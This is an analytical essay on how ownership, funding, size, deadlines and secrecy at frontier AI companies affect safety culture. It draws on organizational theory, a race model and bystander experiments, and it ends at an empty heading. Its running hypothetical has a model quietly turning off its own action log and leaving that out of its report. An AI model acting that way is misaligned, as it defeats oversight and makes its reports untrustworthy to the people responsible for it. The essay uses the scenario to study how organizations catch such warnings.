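# How the Organizational Form of Frontier AI Projects Shapes Their Safety Culture

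## What organizational form and safety culture mean, and how today's AI companies are built

The organizational form of an AI project covers who owns it and pays for it, how many people work on it, how managers divide them into teams, and how much outsiders can see. Its safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that determine how much attention safety gets when it competes with other goals. Only a few companies build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and their forms differ a good deal. The question is whether those differences change what happens when someone inside the company has a safety concern. Much of the vocabulary for discussing this comes from nuclear power, where engineers had to think about the problem decades earlier.

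### One test result, four stages

Suppose an engineer at an AI company is testing a new model a week before its launch. She gives it two hundred routine programming jobs. In eleven of them, the model turns off the program that logs its actions, finishes the job, and doesn't mention in its report that it turned off the logging.

An organization responds to a danger sign only if someone recognizes it, someone raises it, and a person with authority hears the concern and acts on it.

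Problems can be hard to notice. Eleven odd runs look like a fault in the test equipment, and in a big company another team owns the equipment, so she would naturally file a ticket and carry on. She would interpret the runs differently if she knew that a colleague had seen the same behavior in another test last month. She doesn't know because of compartmentalization, the practice of giving each worker only the information needed for their own task.

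Suppose she works it out anyway. The launch date is public, and she would be the person who spoiled it. She may also own shares. Dina (2026) reported in *An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite* that when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026, employees could sell a tenth of their shares on the first day of trading. Even if nobody threatens her, she may wonder whether eleven runs out of two hundred are worth the trouble.

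If she does speak up, her manager tells his manager, each time in fewer words, until the people deciding on the launch read "minor logging issue, under investigation". In a company of thirty she could have told the chief executive over lunch. (Then again, a company of thirty might have had nobody free to run the test.)

Finally, suppose the chief executive gets the full account. A repair would take three weeks, a rival released its model yesterday, and the next round of funding depends on this release. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) includes a fictional story about a company that fails at this point. Its chief risk officer warns that the company's safeguards won't hold for a more capable model. The other executives answer that competitors do less and that the safeguards will have improved by release, and the officer reluctantly signs off. A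 hacker then uses the model in a failed attack on a bank, and the company blocks that one use. When the officer asks for a delay before the next model, the chief executive replies that things turned out fine last time. The officer resigns and keeps quiet, bound by an agreement not to criticize the company, and a more agreeable successor approves the launch. The launch goes ahead even though people noticed the risk, reported it and were heard. The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence that companies behave this way, but it describes a mechanism precisely enough to look for in real ones.

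A concern has to get through all four stages, so the chances multiply. If it has an 80% chance at each stage, its overall chance is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. If the chance at the last stage drops to 10%, the total falls to about 5%, and it could not exceed 10% even if the company were perfect at the other three. These percentages are illustrative; nobody has measured them. A reporting hotline can therefore work perfectly and still change very little, so it matters a lot at which stage a company loses concerns.

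### Culture, rules and accident records

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel of experts advising the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident and expanded on it in 1988. The most cited definition comes from the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), also known as INSAG-4. *Safety Culture* defines the term as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes" in an organization and its people that puts the safety of a nuclear plant ahead of everything else and gives each safety question "the attention warranted by" its importance.

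The panel's definition of safety culture covers both the framework that management sets up, including reporting lines and resources, and the staff's response to it. That is sensible for a plant manager, but it makes it harder to study whether structure affects culture, because part of the structure is already counted as culture. It is cleaner to treat ownership, funding, size, teams and secrecy as organizational form, and to keep "safety culture" for the habits and priorities.

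Safety culture also differs from written rules. The panel wrote that good practices are "not sufficient if applied mechanically", and predicted that every organization would respond to its recommendations with "But this is what we do already". Seven years later, IAEA (1998) still found that nobody had adequately summarized how to apply the idea in practice. One useful method, from the organizational psychologist Edgar Schein as quoted in nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture*, is to compare what an organization professes in its vision statements with its actual policies and behavior, and to find out what is driving the behavior where the two conflict. An AI company may have a rule that a result like the engineer's stops a launch. Its culture shows in whether anyone applies that rule a week before launch, and in what happens afterwards to the person who insisted on it.

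A clean accident record does not prove a good culture either. The IAEA panel held that a plant's safety performance reflects its culture "in the long term". If a careful company has a 5% chance of a serious accident each year and a careless one has 10%, the careful company has an 86% chance of a clean record after three years, and the careless one has 73%. Three years without an accident are therefore only weak evidence of which kind a company is. Most frontier AI companies are young, and their products change every few months, so they may never build up a long enough record to judge by. Smaller things, such as how a company treats near misses and delays, are better evidence. The panel suggested watching how managers talk to staff about a restart that they have put off for safety reasons.

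### Four features that an observer could check

The 1991 recommendations already touch on size, money, deadlines and secrecy. The IAEA panel wanted clear reporting lines with "few and simple interfaces", enough staff and funds for people to work without undue haste, a policy that safety overrides project schedules, and a willingness to be open about safety. The panel presented these recommendations as its members' common view. Such expert judgment is no substitute for a test, which would require observable versions of the four features.

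Team size should be measured by both the number of people and the number of management layers between the person who ran the test and the person who can stop the launch. Layers grow much more slowly than headcount. If every manager oversees eight people, fifty workers need two layers above them and five thousand need five. A company can reduce the number of layers a concern must pass through without shrinking. The panel recommended that large nuclear organizations set up independent safety units reporting to senior management, which lets concerns bypass most of the layers.

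Funding horizon is how long a project can run before its funders expect results. Dividing cash by monthly losses gives an upper limit, but funders can lose patience well before the cash runs out. This may have happened at Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024. 余's *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (2026) recounts that the company planned to go straight for a safe superintelligence, with no products along the way and no short-term commercial pressure. By August 2026 it had raised $7 billion for a staff of a few dozen. But Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported estimates that some of its investors were pressing for progress toward a product, and quoted one of them as expecting a first model within days. If those estimates are right, ample money and a founder's explicit promise held off that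 pressure for about two years.

Publicity pressure comes from announced dates, public promises, press attention and visible rivals. An observer can count the days between an announcement and a launch, or the competing models released in the same month. Dates and rivals should be counted separately, because a deadline can put pressure on people even when they have no competitors. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly argue that the Chernobyl plant was a state project without international competitors, and that easing competition between AI companies would not by itself prevent accidents.

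Secrecy limits what staff may know, as seen in their file permissions, and what they may say outside, as seen in their contracts. It can also be selective. Safe Superintelligence guards its research closely and showed the public none of it, but the chipmaker Nvidia got a rare look before investing in July 2026.

It isn't obvious whether any of these features helps or hurts safety culture. Messages get lost in large companies, but these companies can also pay people to look for problems full-time. Press attention makes both delays and broken safety promises embarrassing.

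### Seven companies in 2026

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion, according to Financial Times reporting relayed in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). It spent about $2.60 for every dollar of revenue and has to cover the difference with money from elsewhere. In June 2026 it filed confidentially for a stock listing (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*). *AI* (Parekh, 2026) gave 2027 as the target for the listing.

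Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, more than the $75 billion that SpaceX, the rocket company that owns SpaceXAI, had raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's October prospectus, put Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. Even with the proceeds of the listing, cash would cover about a quarter of those commitments. The rest would have to come from revenue or more investors, and both depend on Anthropic building models that sell.

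Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' interests. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust generally elects most of the board, while the founders' company holds 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders as a whole.

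The table compares these companies with the others. "Closed" means outsiders can use a model only through a service, and "open weights" means anyone can download the numbers that make up the model and run it.

| Company | Legal form | Main funder | Approximate size | Product pressure | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit foundation | Private investors and customers | $34 billion spent in 2025 | High: sells ChatGPT, preparing a listing | Leading models closed |
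| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation, listed November 2026 | Stockholders and customers | $131 billion on hand in October 2026 | High: sells Claude, now answers to the stock market | Leading models closed; must publish accounts |
| Google DeepMind | Division of Alphabet, a listed company | Alphabet, largely from advertising | Parent has well over 100,000 employees | High: supplies Google's products | Leading models closed, some smaller ones with open weights |
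| Meta | AI unit of a listed company under its founder's voting control | Meta, largely from advertising | Parent has tens of thousands of employees | High: supplies Meta's apps | Released its Llama models with open weights |
| SpaceXAI | Part of SpaceX, listed June 2026 | SpaceX and its stockholders | Parent raised $75 billion at its listing | High: sells the chatbot Grok | Open weights for some older models |
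| Safe Superintelligence | Private company | Venture investors and Nvidia | Over 50 employees in August 2026, according to Globes | Low by design, reportedly rising | Research secret |
| DeepSeek | Private Chinese company | Started with money from the hedge fund High-Flyer | Around 200 people in early 2025 | Lower: less dependent on outside investors at the start | Open weights and technical papers |

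Size is the hardest column to compare. Alphabet's total workforce is a poor guide to how many people train its models, and a poorer one to how many managers stand between a tester and a launch decision. Even a tiny company's staff is hard to count. 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026) found 33 people on LinkedIn who named Safe Superintelligence as their employer, a month before the Israeli paper reported more than fifty. Size measured by computing power can also change quickly. Safe Superintelligence expected Nvidia's money to increase its computing power tenfold within twelve months, according to Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026).

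### Why cause is hard to establish

Seven companies are too few to separate the effects of the four features. Even if each feature is rated only "high" or "low", there are 16 possible combinations, and seven companies can cover at most seven of them. Isolating the effect of secrecy would require two companies that are otherwise alike. The closest pair may be Safe Superintelligence, which is secretive, and DeepSeek, which is quite open. Both are small and started with relatively patient backers. But they work under different governments, and only DeepSeek has spent years serving models to the public, so secrecy would be only one of several possible explanations for any difference in how they treat a warning.

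Following one company over time avoids some of this, but the features tend to change together. Within weeks, Anthropic's listing brought in new shareholders, drew press attention, gave staff a market for their shares and required the company to disclose more. If its engineers raise more or fewer concerns in 2027, the listing may be the cause, but no statistical method can use a single case to separate the effects of these changes.

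People also choose where they work. According to Globes, Sutskever wanted to hold OpenAI's models back for safety's sake, fell out with its chief executive, Sam Altman, and left to start his own company. If that company turns out to be unusually careful, the reason might be its small size and patient funding, or it might be that it hired careful people, whom OpenAI then no longer has. Founders also choose the form. In its prospectus, Anthropic presents its legal structure as consistent with a commitment to safety, which would mean that the culture came before the form.

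Accident investigations don't fully get around these problems, even though investigators can reconstruct what happened. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, draws on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson to explain that investigators who trace a chain of events back to a "root cause" tend to stop at a broken part or a person's mistake. Hindsight makes this worse by drawing attention to what somebody did wrong and away from what made sense at the time. Dobbe's example is a fatal crash in 2016 of a Tesla driving on Autopilot. In its first statement, the company stressed that neither the driver nor the software had noticed a white trailer against a bright sky. Federal investigators acknowledged the human errors but also found that the system's design had let the driver disengage for long stretches. Investigators looking into the engineer's eleven runs could make the same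 mistake if they found her ticket and asked why she hadn't raised the alarm more forcefully, when on the day it was one ticket among hundreds.

Evidence from elsewhere can fill some of the gap. Random assignment in experiments removes the problem of self-selection, though a laboratory task is very different from a real launch. Other industries have enough firms for statistical analysis, but the results are useful only if those firms resemble AI companies in the relevant ways. Internal documents can show where a particular concern stopped being passed on, but they can't reliably show how many stopped earlier, because concerns that nobody noticed or dared to write down leave no record.

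## What organizational theory predicts

Theories of how organizations lose track of danger come mostly from accidents and near misses in other fields, such as nuclear power, shipping and medicine. Few of the theorists wrote directly about funding horizons or press attention, so predicting the effects of all four features takes some extrapolation. But the theories propose fairly specific mechanisms, and evidence could settle some of the conflicts between them.

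### Normal accidents against high reliability

Sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the reactor accident at Three Mile Island, traces some disasters to two properties of the technology. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators can't immediately understand. Tight coupling means that a disturbance in one part spreads quickly, with little slack in which to stop it. A system with both properties will eventually have an accident that nobody could have foreseen, however careful the staff are.

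A frontier AI model is complex in this sense. Suppose the people who trained the engineer's model rewarded it for finishing jobs quickly, and the logging program slows jobs down. The model might then turn off its own log, even though each team did its work properly and nobody planned that result. Coupling depends more on the company. A company that serves a model from its own computers can postpone or withdraw it, but nobody can recall open weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A public launch date, or a funding round that depends on the launch, also tightens the coupling because it leaves no time to understand a surprise in testing. Perrow would therefore expect short funding horizons and publicity pressure to do harm, as would large size, insofar as more teams create more interactions.

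Perrow doubted that extra safeguards would help, since each one adds a part that can interact with the rest of the system. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. He also saw a conflict between centralized and decentralized control of such systems. As *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) summarizes it, centralized decisions keep everyone's actions in line and decentralized ones let people on the spot react quickly, but an organization can't fully have both.

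A group at the University of California, Berkeley, started from the opposite observation, that some organizations run dangerous technology for years with hardly a serious accident. Karlene Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, recalls that she, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin began this research in the mid-1980s and Karl Weick soon joined them. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and power grids, and called them high-reliability organizations. Weick and others drew a set of habits from these studies, which Dietterich (2018) applies to AI in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*. In these organizations, staff study every near miss and take a quiet period as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough. Anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations. Reports of anomalies go to the whole organization, in the hope that someone will understand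 them.

In a company like that, the engineer could have stopped the launch herself, and her report would have reached the colleague who had seen the same behavior a month earlier. The Berkeley group's answer to the bind was to centralize goals and culture and leave decisions to the operators. On this view, compartmentalization and any shortage of money for training and second checks are serious obstacles. Size is not a major one, since an aircraft carrier has a crew of about five thousand.

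Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that the high reliability group studied the wrong organizations. Air traffic control is safe because its designers decoupled it. They divided the sky into sectors, and controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay its flights or send them elsewhere, and its staff understand their equipment almost completely. Both cases are consistent with Perrow, who expected trouble only in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. These organizations are a poor match for frontier AI projects, whose developers can't predict much of what a new model will do.

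But Dulac and colleagues also find Perrow too pessimistic, because the only remedy he considered was redundancy (backup devices and duplicate checks). Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen the coupling. An AI company might do this by adding spare weeks to its schedule, or by releasing a model first to a few customers whose access it can cut off.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose the American nuclear arsenal, which looked like a success for the high-reliability school because no accident had ever caused a nuclear explosion. In the records he found a long series of close calls. One night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At a base in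 Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned that alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and the pilots stopped only when someone drove a car onto the runway, flashing its lights. In 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. The Air Force kept bombers circling there so that, if the radar went silent, a crew could check whether an attack had destroyed it. If the bomber had hit the radar, the crash might have looked like the start of a war.

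Sagan concluded that this history fitted Perrow's theory better. He also stressed that military units had reasons to hide near misses from their superiors, and that secrecy kept others from learning about them. His test isn't decisive, because a defender of the high-reliability school can take the same near misses as proof that the safeguards held.

Part of the dispute is about time. An accident that is certain to happen within ten thousand years hardly matters to a plant that will run for forty. Williams and Yampolskiy describe other researchers' attempt to reconcile the two sides on this basis. An organization can be highly reliable for years while its daily practice slowly departs from written procedure. A normal accident becomes possible when an emergency suddenly requires the close coordination that the organization has lost.

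### Drift toward the safety boundary

Jens Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) offers an explanation of how work gradually becomes unsafe without anyone deciding that it should. It describes work as moving within a space that has three boundaries. Beyond the first the company goes broke, beyond the second staff have more work than they can bear, and beyond the third the operation is unsafe. People keep trying small variations in how they do a job. Managers favor the cheaper ones and staff favor the easier ones, so over time the work moves away from the first two boundaries and toward the third.

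The movement is hard to see because hazardous systems have several defenses. If one team skips its check, nothing happens, since the other defenses still hold. Whether the team can safely skip it then depends on which checks other teams have quietly dropped. Rasmussen's main example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987. People in different departments had made separate decisions about equipment, passenger numbers, docking and crew schedules, each trying to save time or money, and none of them could see how those decisions combined. The same could happen at an AI company if the engineer's team shortened its tests because it expected the team that reads the logs to catch anything it missed, while that team cut back because it believed the tests were thorough.

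On this account, a short funding horizon or a visible rival speeds up the drift, while extra departments and compartmentalization make it harder to notice. Rasmussen had little hope for safety campaigns, because they counter the drift only as long as someone keeps them going. He also warned that people tend to use up any extra margin that engineers give them. He preferred to make the boundary visible to the people working near it.

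Drift is easy to find in hindsight, as is normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a warning sign as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. Almost any accident has some departure from procedure in its history, and Rasmussen pointed out that workers practically never follow rules to the letter; civil servants do so as a form of strike. A fair test would measure the gap between written and actual practice before anything goes wrong, and check whether it widens faster in companies under more pressure.

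### How leaders receive bad news

The sociologist Ron Westrum put much more weight on leaders. He sorted organizations into three cultures by how information flows through them. DORA, a research program on software teams, summarizes the scheme in its guide *Generative organizational culture*. Pathological (power-oriented) organizations punish people who bring bad news. Bureaucratic (rule-oriented) organizations neglect them. Generative (performance-oriented) organizations want to hear bad news and teach people to bring it.

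Westrum also distinguished six responses to a sign of trouble. The engineer's managers could tell her to drop the matter, treat her eleven runs as an isolated oddity, or draft a reassuring statement. They could also patch this one model, check every model from the same training, or ask what in the company's methods had produced the behavior. Westrum associated the first response with pathological organizations and the last two with generative ones.

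Organizational form plays little part in Westrum's theory. In it, staff infer what their leaders care about from what those leaders reward and punish, and adjust their behavior. If Westrum is right, a large listed company and a small secretive one could both be generative, and the four features would matter only through the leaders they attract and the behavior those leaders reward. Of these theories, his comes closest to predicting that form makes little difference. It is also partly circular, because it classifies organizations by how they treat bad news and then predicts how they will treat bad news. Westrum acknowledged that the theory had many supporting case studies but few systematic tests.

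In *Sounds of Silence*, a short version of their 2000 paper, Morrison and Milliken connect leaders' attitudes back to organizational form. Their explanation of why whole workforces keep quiet about problems everyone can see starts with managers, who fear criticism, especially from below, and who often assume that staff are self-interested and that agreement is healthy. Such managers open few channels for upward communication and show annoyance at unwelcome news. Employees discuss what happens to people who speak up. If someone objects to a plan and then misses a promotion, colleagues may decide that the objection was the reason, even when it wasn't. The belief that spreads is roughly the opposite of psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can raise problems without punishment.

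Morrison and Milliken expect more silence in tall hierarchies, where top managers hardly know the people at the bottom, and in highly competitive industries with shrinking resources. AI companies only partly meet the second condition, since competition is intense but investors have so far kept supplying money. But shared beliefs form most easily where people work closely together and few leave, so a close team of fifty could settle on silence faster than a company of five thousand. It could just as easily settle on candor if the first few people to object are taken seriously.

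The evidence they give is thin. In a survey of 845 line managers that they cite, only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organization encouraged people to express opinions openly. Of the working MBA students they interviewed, 85% had at some point felt unable to raise a concern. But MBA students aren't a random sample of employees, and the 85% includes anyone who had felt this way even once in their career. Neither figure compares tall organizations with flat ones.

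### What each management layer costs

A warning can get lost in a tall hierarchy even when nobody is afraid to pass it on. This is part of what sociologists call structural secrecy, the way division of labor and hierarchy hide information that nobody intends to conceal. The chances of passing a warning on multiply across layers, as they do across the four stages. If each layer passes it on with probability 0.8 (again an invented figure), it gets through two layers 64% of the time and six layers 26% of the time.

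If the engineer can also use a direct channel to the chief executive, and that single step also works 80% of the time, the warning is lost only when both the direct channel and the ordinary route fail. That happens in 0.74 × 0.2 = 15% of cases, so delivery rises from 26% to 85%. Adding a second chain of six managers instead, separate from the first, raises delivery only to 46%.

Delivery reaches 85% only if everyone with a concern uses the direct channel. If fear keeps 70% of them from using it, delivery falls to 44%. This drop is a reason to offer the anonymous channels that Morrison and Milliken recommend.

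The benefit of a second chain depends on how independent it is of the first. Managers in one company share a chief executive, a bonus scheme and a launch date, so whatever blocks a warning in one chain will probably block it in the other. A second chain raises the share of warnings that reach the top from 74% to 93% in a company where each layer passes on 95% of them, but only from 8% to 15% where each layer passes on 65%.

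A second chain can even backfire, as Perrow feared safeguards in general could. If each manager relaxes a little because the other chain exists, and the chance of passing on a warning drops from 0.8 to 0.7 at each layer, two chains deliver 22% of warnings, compared with 26% for a single chain at 0.8.

An independent check usually requires an outsider, and such checks seem to be rare even in published safety research. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue acceptable goals. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to disprove its central claim. With so small a sample, the true share of papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28%, and published papers are only a rough guide to what companies do internally.

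All these figures also rest on the assumption that every warning is worth delivering, but managers filter out noise as well. Suppose a month brings 10 real warnings and 1,000 false alarms, and each layer passes on half of the false ones. After six layers, the chief executive sees about 3 real warnings and 16 false ones. A direct channel that lets through 80% of everything delivers 8 real warnings and 800 false ones. An executive with 808 messages may well read none of them, so the channel needs capable people to sort what comes in.

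### When knowing more about rivals is dangerous

The problems discussed so far arise inside one organization, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how teams affect each other when they race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

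A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity. When *e* is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. The higher *μ* is, the more skill matters relative to cutting corners.

The teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which each picks the safety level that is best for it given the others' choices. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the cut gains the team *εse*/*μ*. The cut also adds risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, for an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at full safety if that exceeds 1. With two teams, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1, both choose *s* = 0.5 and the race ends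 in disaster half the time, although both would do better if both chose full safety.

Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams know more. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
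| Two teams, *μ* = 2, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *μ* = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak skimps on safety to stay in the race, while a strong team can be careful. Private knowledge is therefore dangerous mainly when all the teams are weak. When everything is public, the leader knows exactly how close the runner-up is and gives up only as much safety as it must to stay ahead. Its safety level is its lead divided by *e*, so a lead of 0.3 with *e* = 1 gives a safety level of 0.3, or a 70% chance of disaster.

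This complicates the case for openness, because Safe Superintelligence's refusal to show its research might reduce the pressure on rivals to race, and DeepSeek's technical papers might increase it. But the model only covers information about who is ahead. A company can publish its failed safety tests and near misses without revealing its lead, and the model gives no reason against doing so.

The result is also fragile because, as Armstrong and colleagues note, secrecy can get in the way of trust. If openness halved enmity in the first race in the table, the risk with all capabilities public would be 23%, lower than the 33% for two hostile teams that each keep their capability secret. The safest column also no longer applies. In 2013 it was plausible that teams didn't know how hard AI would be or which route would work, but companies now sell their models, and anyone can compare them. The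 realistic choice is between the last two columns, which differ less, and either can be safer.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, having fewer teams reduces danger in most settings, so they suggest encouraging groups to merge. A merged group would be larger, with more layers between a tester and a decision, so an engineer's warning could get lost. The model leaves out this problem because it represents each team as a single decision-maker who knows its own risk exactly.

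### Predictions by feature

The table has two rows for secrecy because the prediction depends on whether a company withholds information from its own staff or from its rivals. Several entries extend a theory to a feature that its author didn't discuss directly.

| Feature | Reasons to expect harm | Reasons to expect benefit or little effect | Do the theories disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large team | Perrow: more unplanned interactions. Rasmussen: nobody sees the whole. Morrison and Milliken: tall hierarchies encourage silence | High-reliability school: large crews can be safe if anyone may halt the work. Westrum: leaders matter more. Armstrong and colleagues: mergers leave fewer teams racing | Yes, strongly |
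| Short funding horizon | Perrow: less slack. Rasmussen: faster drift. High-reliability school: less training and checking | Westrum: good leaders can resist it | Only about how much it matters |
| Publicity pressure | Perrow: deadlines tighten coupling. Rasmussen: competition speeds drift. Armstrong and colleagues: a close, visible rival lowers safety | Westrum: depends on what leaders reward | Little, but none of them covers press attention that embarrasses a careless company |
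| Secrecy toward staff | High-reliability school and Sagan: near misses don't reach those who could learn from them. Rasmussen: teams can't see which defenses others have dropped | None offers a safety benefit | No |
| Secrecy toward rivals | Sagan: others can't learn from near misses. Armstrong and colleagues: secrecy can undermine trust | Armstrong and colleagues: teams that know less about each other may cut fewer corners | Yes, even within the race model |

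## Experiments and staff surveys on who speaks up

Two of the four features are fairly easy to reproduce in a laboratory. Psychologists can vary how many people witness a problem and how rushed they are, and assign people to these conditions at random. A funding horizon is much harder to reproduce, and the only element of secrecy in these experiments is that the psychologists kept some subjects apart.

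### One witness or five

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) put New York University students in separate rooms to discuss the problems of college life over an intercom. One of the voices was a tape recording of a man who mentioned that he was prone to seizures. On his next turn, he began to stammer, asked for help and choked. Only one microphone worked at a time, so each student couldn't find out what anyone else was doing about it. The psychologists timed how long each student took to leave the room and tell the assistant down the hall.

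Some students believed that they alone could hear the man. Others believed that one or four more people were listening.

| Witnesses, including the student | Students tested | Reported before the voice cut out | Average time to report | Chance that at least one witness reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

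The last column is calculated because each student was actually alone with a tape recorder. If five witnesses act independently and each has a 31% chance of reporting, all five stay in their rooms 0.69⁵ ≈ 16% of the time, so the man gets help 84% of the time, no more often than with one witness.

The answer depends on how much time is allowed. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone students had reported, and none of those who thought they were one of five witnesses had. After six minutes, every lone student had reported, compared with 62% in the five-witness condition. If each of five people has a 62% chance of reporting, the chance that at least one does is 99%. So extra witnesses in this experiment mostly delayed a report rather than preventing it. That delay matters to someone having a seizure, and it may also matter a week before a launch.

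The match between 84% and 85% is also partly luck. The 31% comes from four students out of thirteen, so the true figure could plausibly be from 13% to 58%. That puts the group's chance between about 50% and 99%. The experiment does show quite clearly that each person became slower and less likely to act.

Darley and Latané's explanation is diffusion of responsibility. When five people hear a cry for help, each bears only part of the duty and the blame, and each can assume that someone else has already gone to help. The students who didn't help were still concerned about the man. Many had trembling hands, and they often asked whether he was all right when the experimenter came in. They seemed to be still deciding what to do. A compartmentalized company puts its staff in much the same position. The engineer with the eleven odd runs knows that other teams can see the logs, but not whether any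 of them has done anything about the runs.

Letting people see each other doesn't necessarily help. In another experiment from 1968, Latané and Darley had people fill in a questionnaire, some alone and some in groups of three. According to the CNM psychology textbook, the experimenters then let white smoke in through a wall vent. Of the people who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke. When a participant sat with two accomplices who ignored it, only 10% did. In groups of three genuine participants, somebody reported it in 38% of cases. If each of the three had been as likely to report it as a person alone, and had acted independently, the figure would have been 1 − 0.25³, or 98%.

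Here the extra observers made a report less likely, even for the group as a whole. The usual explanation is that each person took the others' calm as a sign that the smoke was harmless. On this account, they failed to notice a problem, whereas the students who heard the seizure knew something was wrong and failed to report it. The difference affects which remedies work. Posting test results where the whole company can read them should help with diffusion of responsibility, because staff can check whether anyone has responded. But if forty colleagues scroll past the engineer's eleven runs without commenting, she may conclude there is nothing to worry about.

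### When somebody usually steps in

Darley and Latané began their work after newspapers reported that 38 people had watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964 and done nothing. Later researchers questioned that account. *Would I be Helped?*, by Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, analyzed security camera footage of 219 public disputes in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from animated disagreements to serious violence. In 90.9% of them, at least one bystander tried to calm things down or help a victim. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and nearly four intervened. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds that someone would step in by 1.1, so ten more would raise an 80% chance to about 91%.

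This doesn't refute the seizure experiment. About a quarter of the bystanders intervened, close to the 31% of students who reported in the five-witness condition, and Philpot and colleagues had no lone bystanders to compare them with. They also defined intervening broadly, counting even a calming gesture, though the footage was silent, so they missed anyone who only shouted. The footage does undermine the inference that because each person does less, nobody does anything.

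The laboratory evidence as a whole also points to a smaller effect than the famous experiment. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by an average of 0.35 standard deviations. If half of all lone witnesses would help, a reduction of that size means about 36% would help when others are present. Among five witnesses deciding independently, at least one would still help 89% of the time, compared with 50% for a lone witness. By this arithmetic, a larger team is an advantage if its members decide independently.

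The weak point is the assumption that people decide independently whether to speak up, as it was with a second chain of managers. Colleagues also read each other's reactions, as people did in the smoke-filled room experiment. Suppose that in half of all cases something that affects the whole team, such as a manager's known impatience, keeps everyone quiet, and that in the other half each of five people has a 72% chance of speaking. Each person still speaks 36% of the time overall, but the chance that at least one of them does is just under 50%, compared with 89% if they decided independently. Hiring another fifty people would barely raise it.

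Fischer and colleagues also found that the effect weakens when the situation looks dangerous and when the bystanders aren't strangers. The British Psychological Society gives figures from an earlier experiment by Fischer's team, in which a man became violent toward a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50% of people sitting alone went to help her, compared with 6% of those sitting with another participant. When he was large and brutal, the figures were 44% and 40%, because the obvious danger left little doubt that she needed help.

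Early warnings about an AI model are seldom this obvious. Eleven runs out of two hundred could be a software fault, so they are more like the smoke than the street fight. If the pattern carries over, large teams should do worst with ambiguous signs and reasonably well with alarming ones. A company could therefore decide in advance what counts as an incident. If a written rule requires staff to report any disabled log to the safety team, the engineer no longer has to judge whether hers is serious enough.

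### People in a hurry

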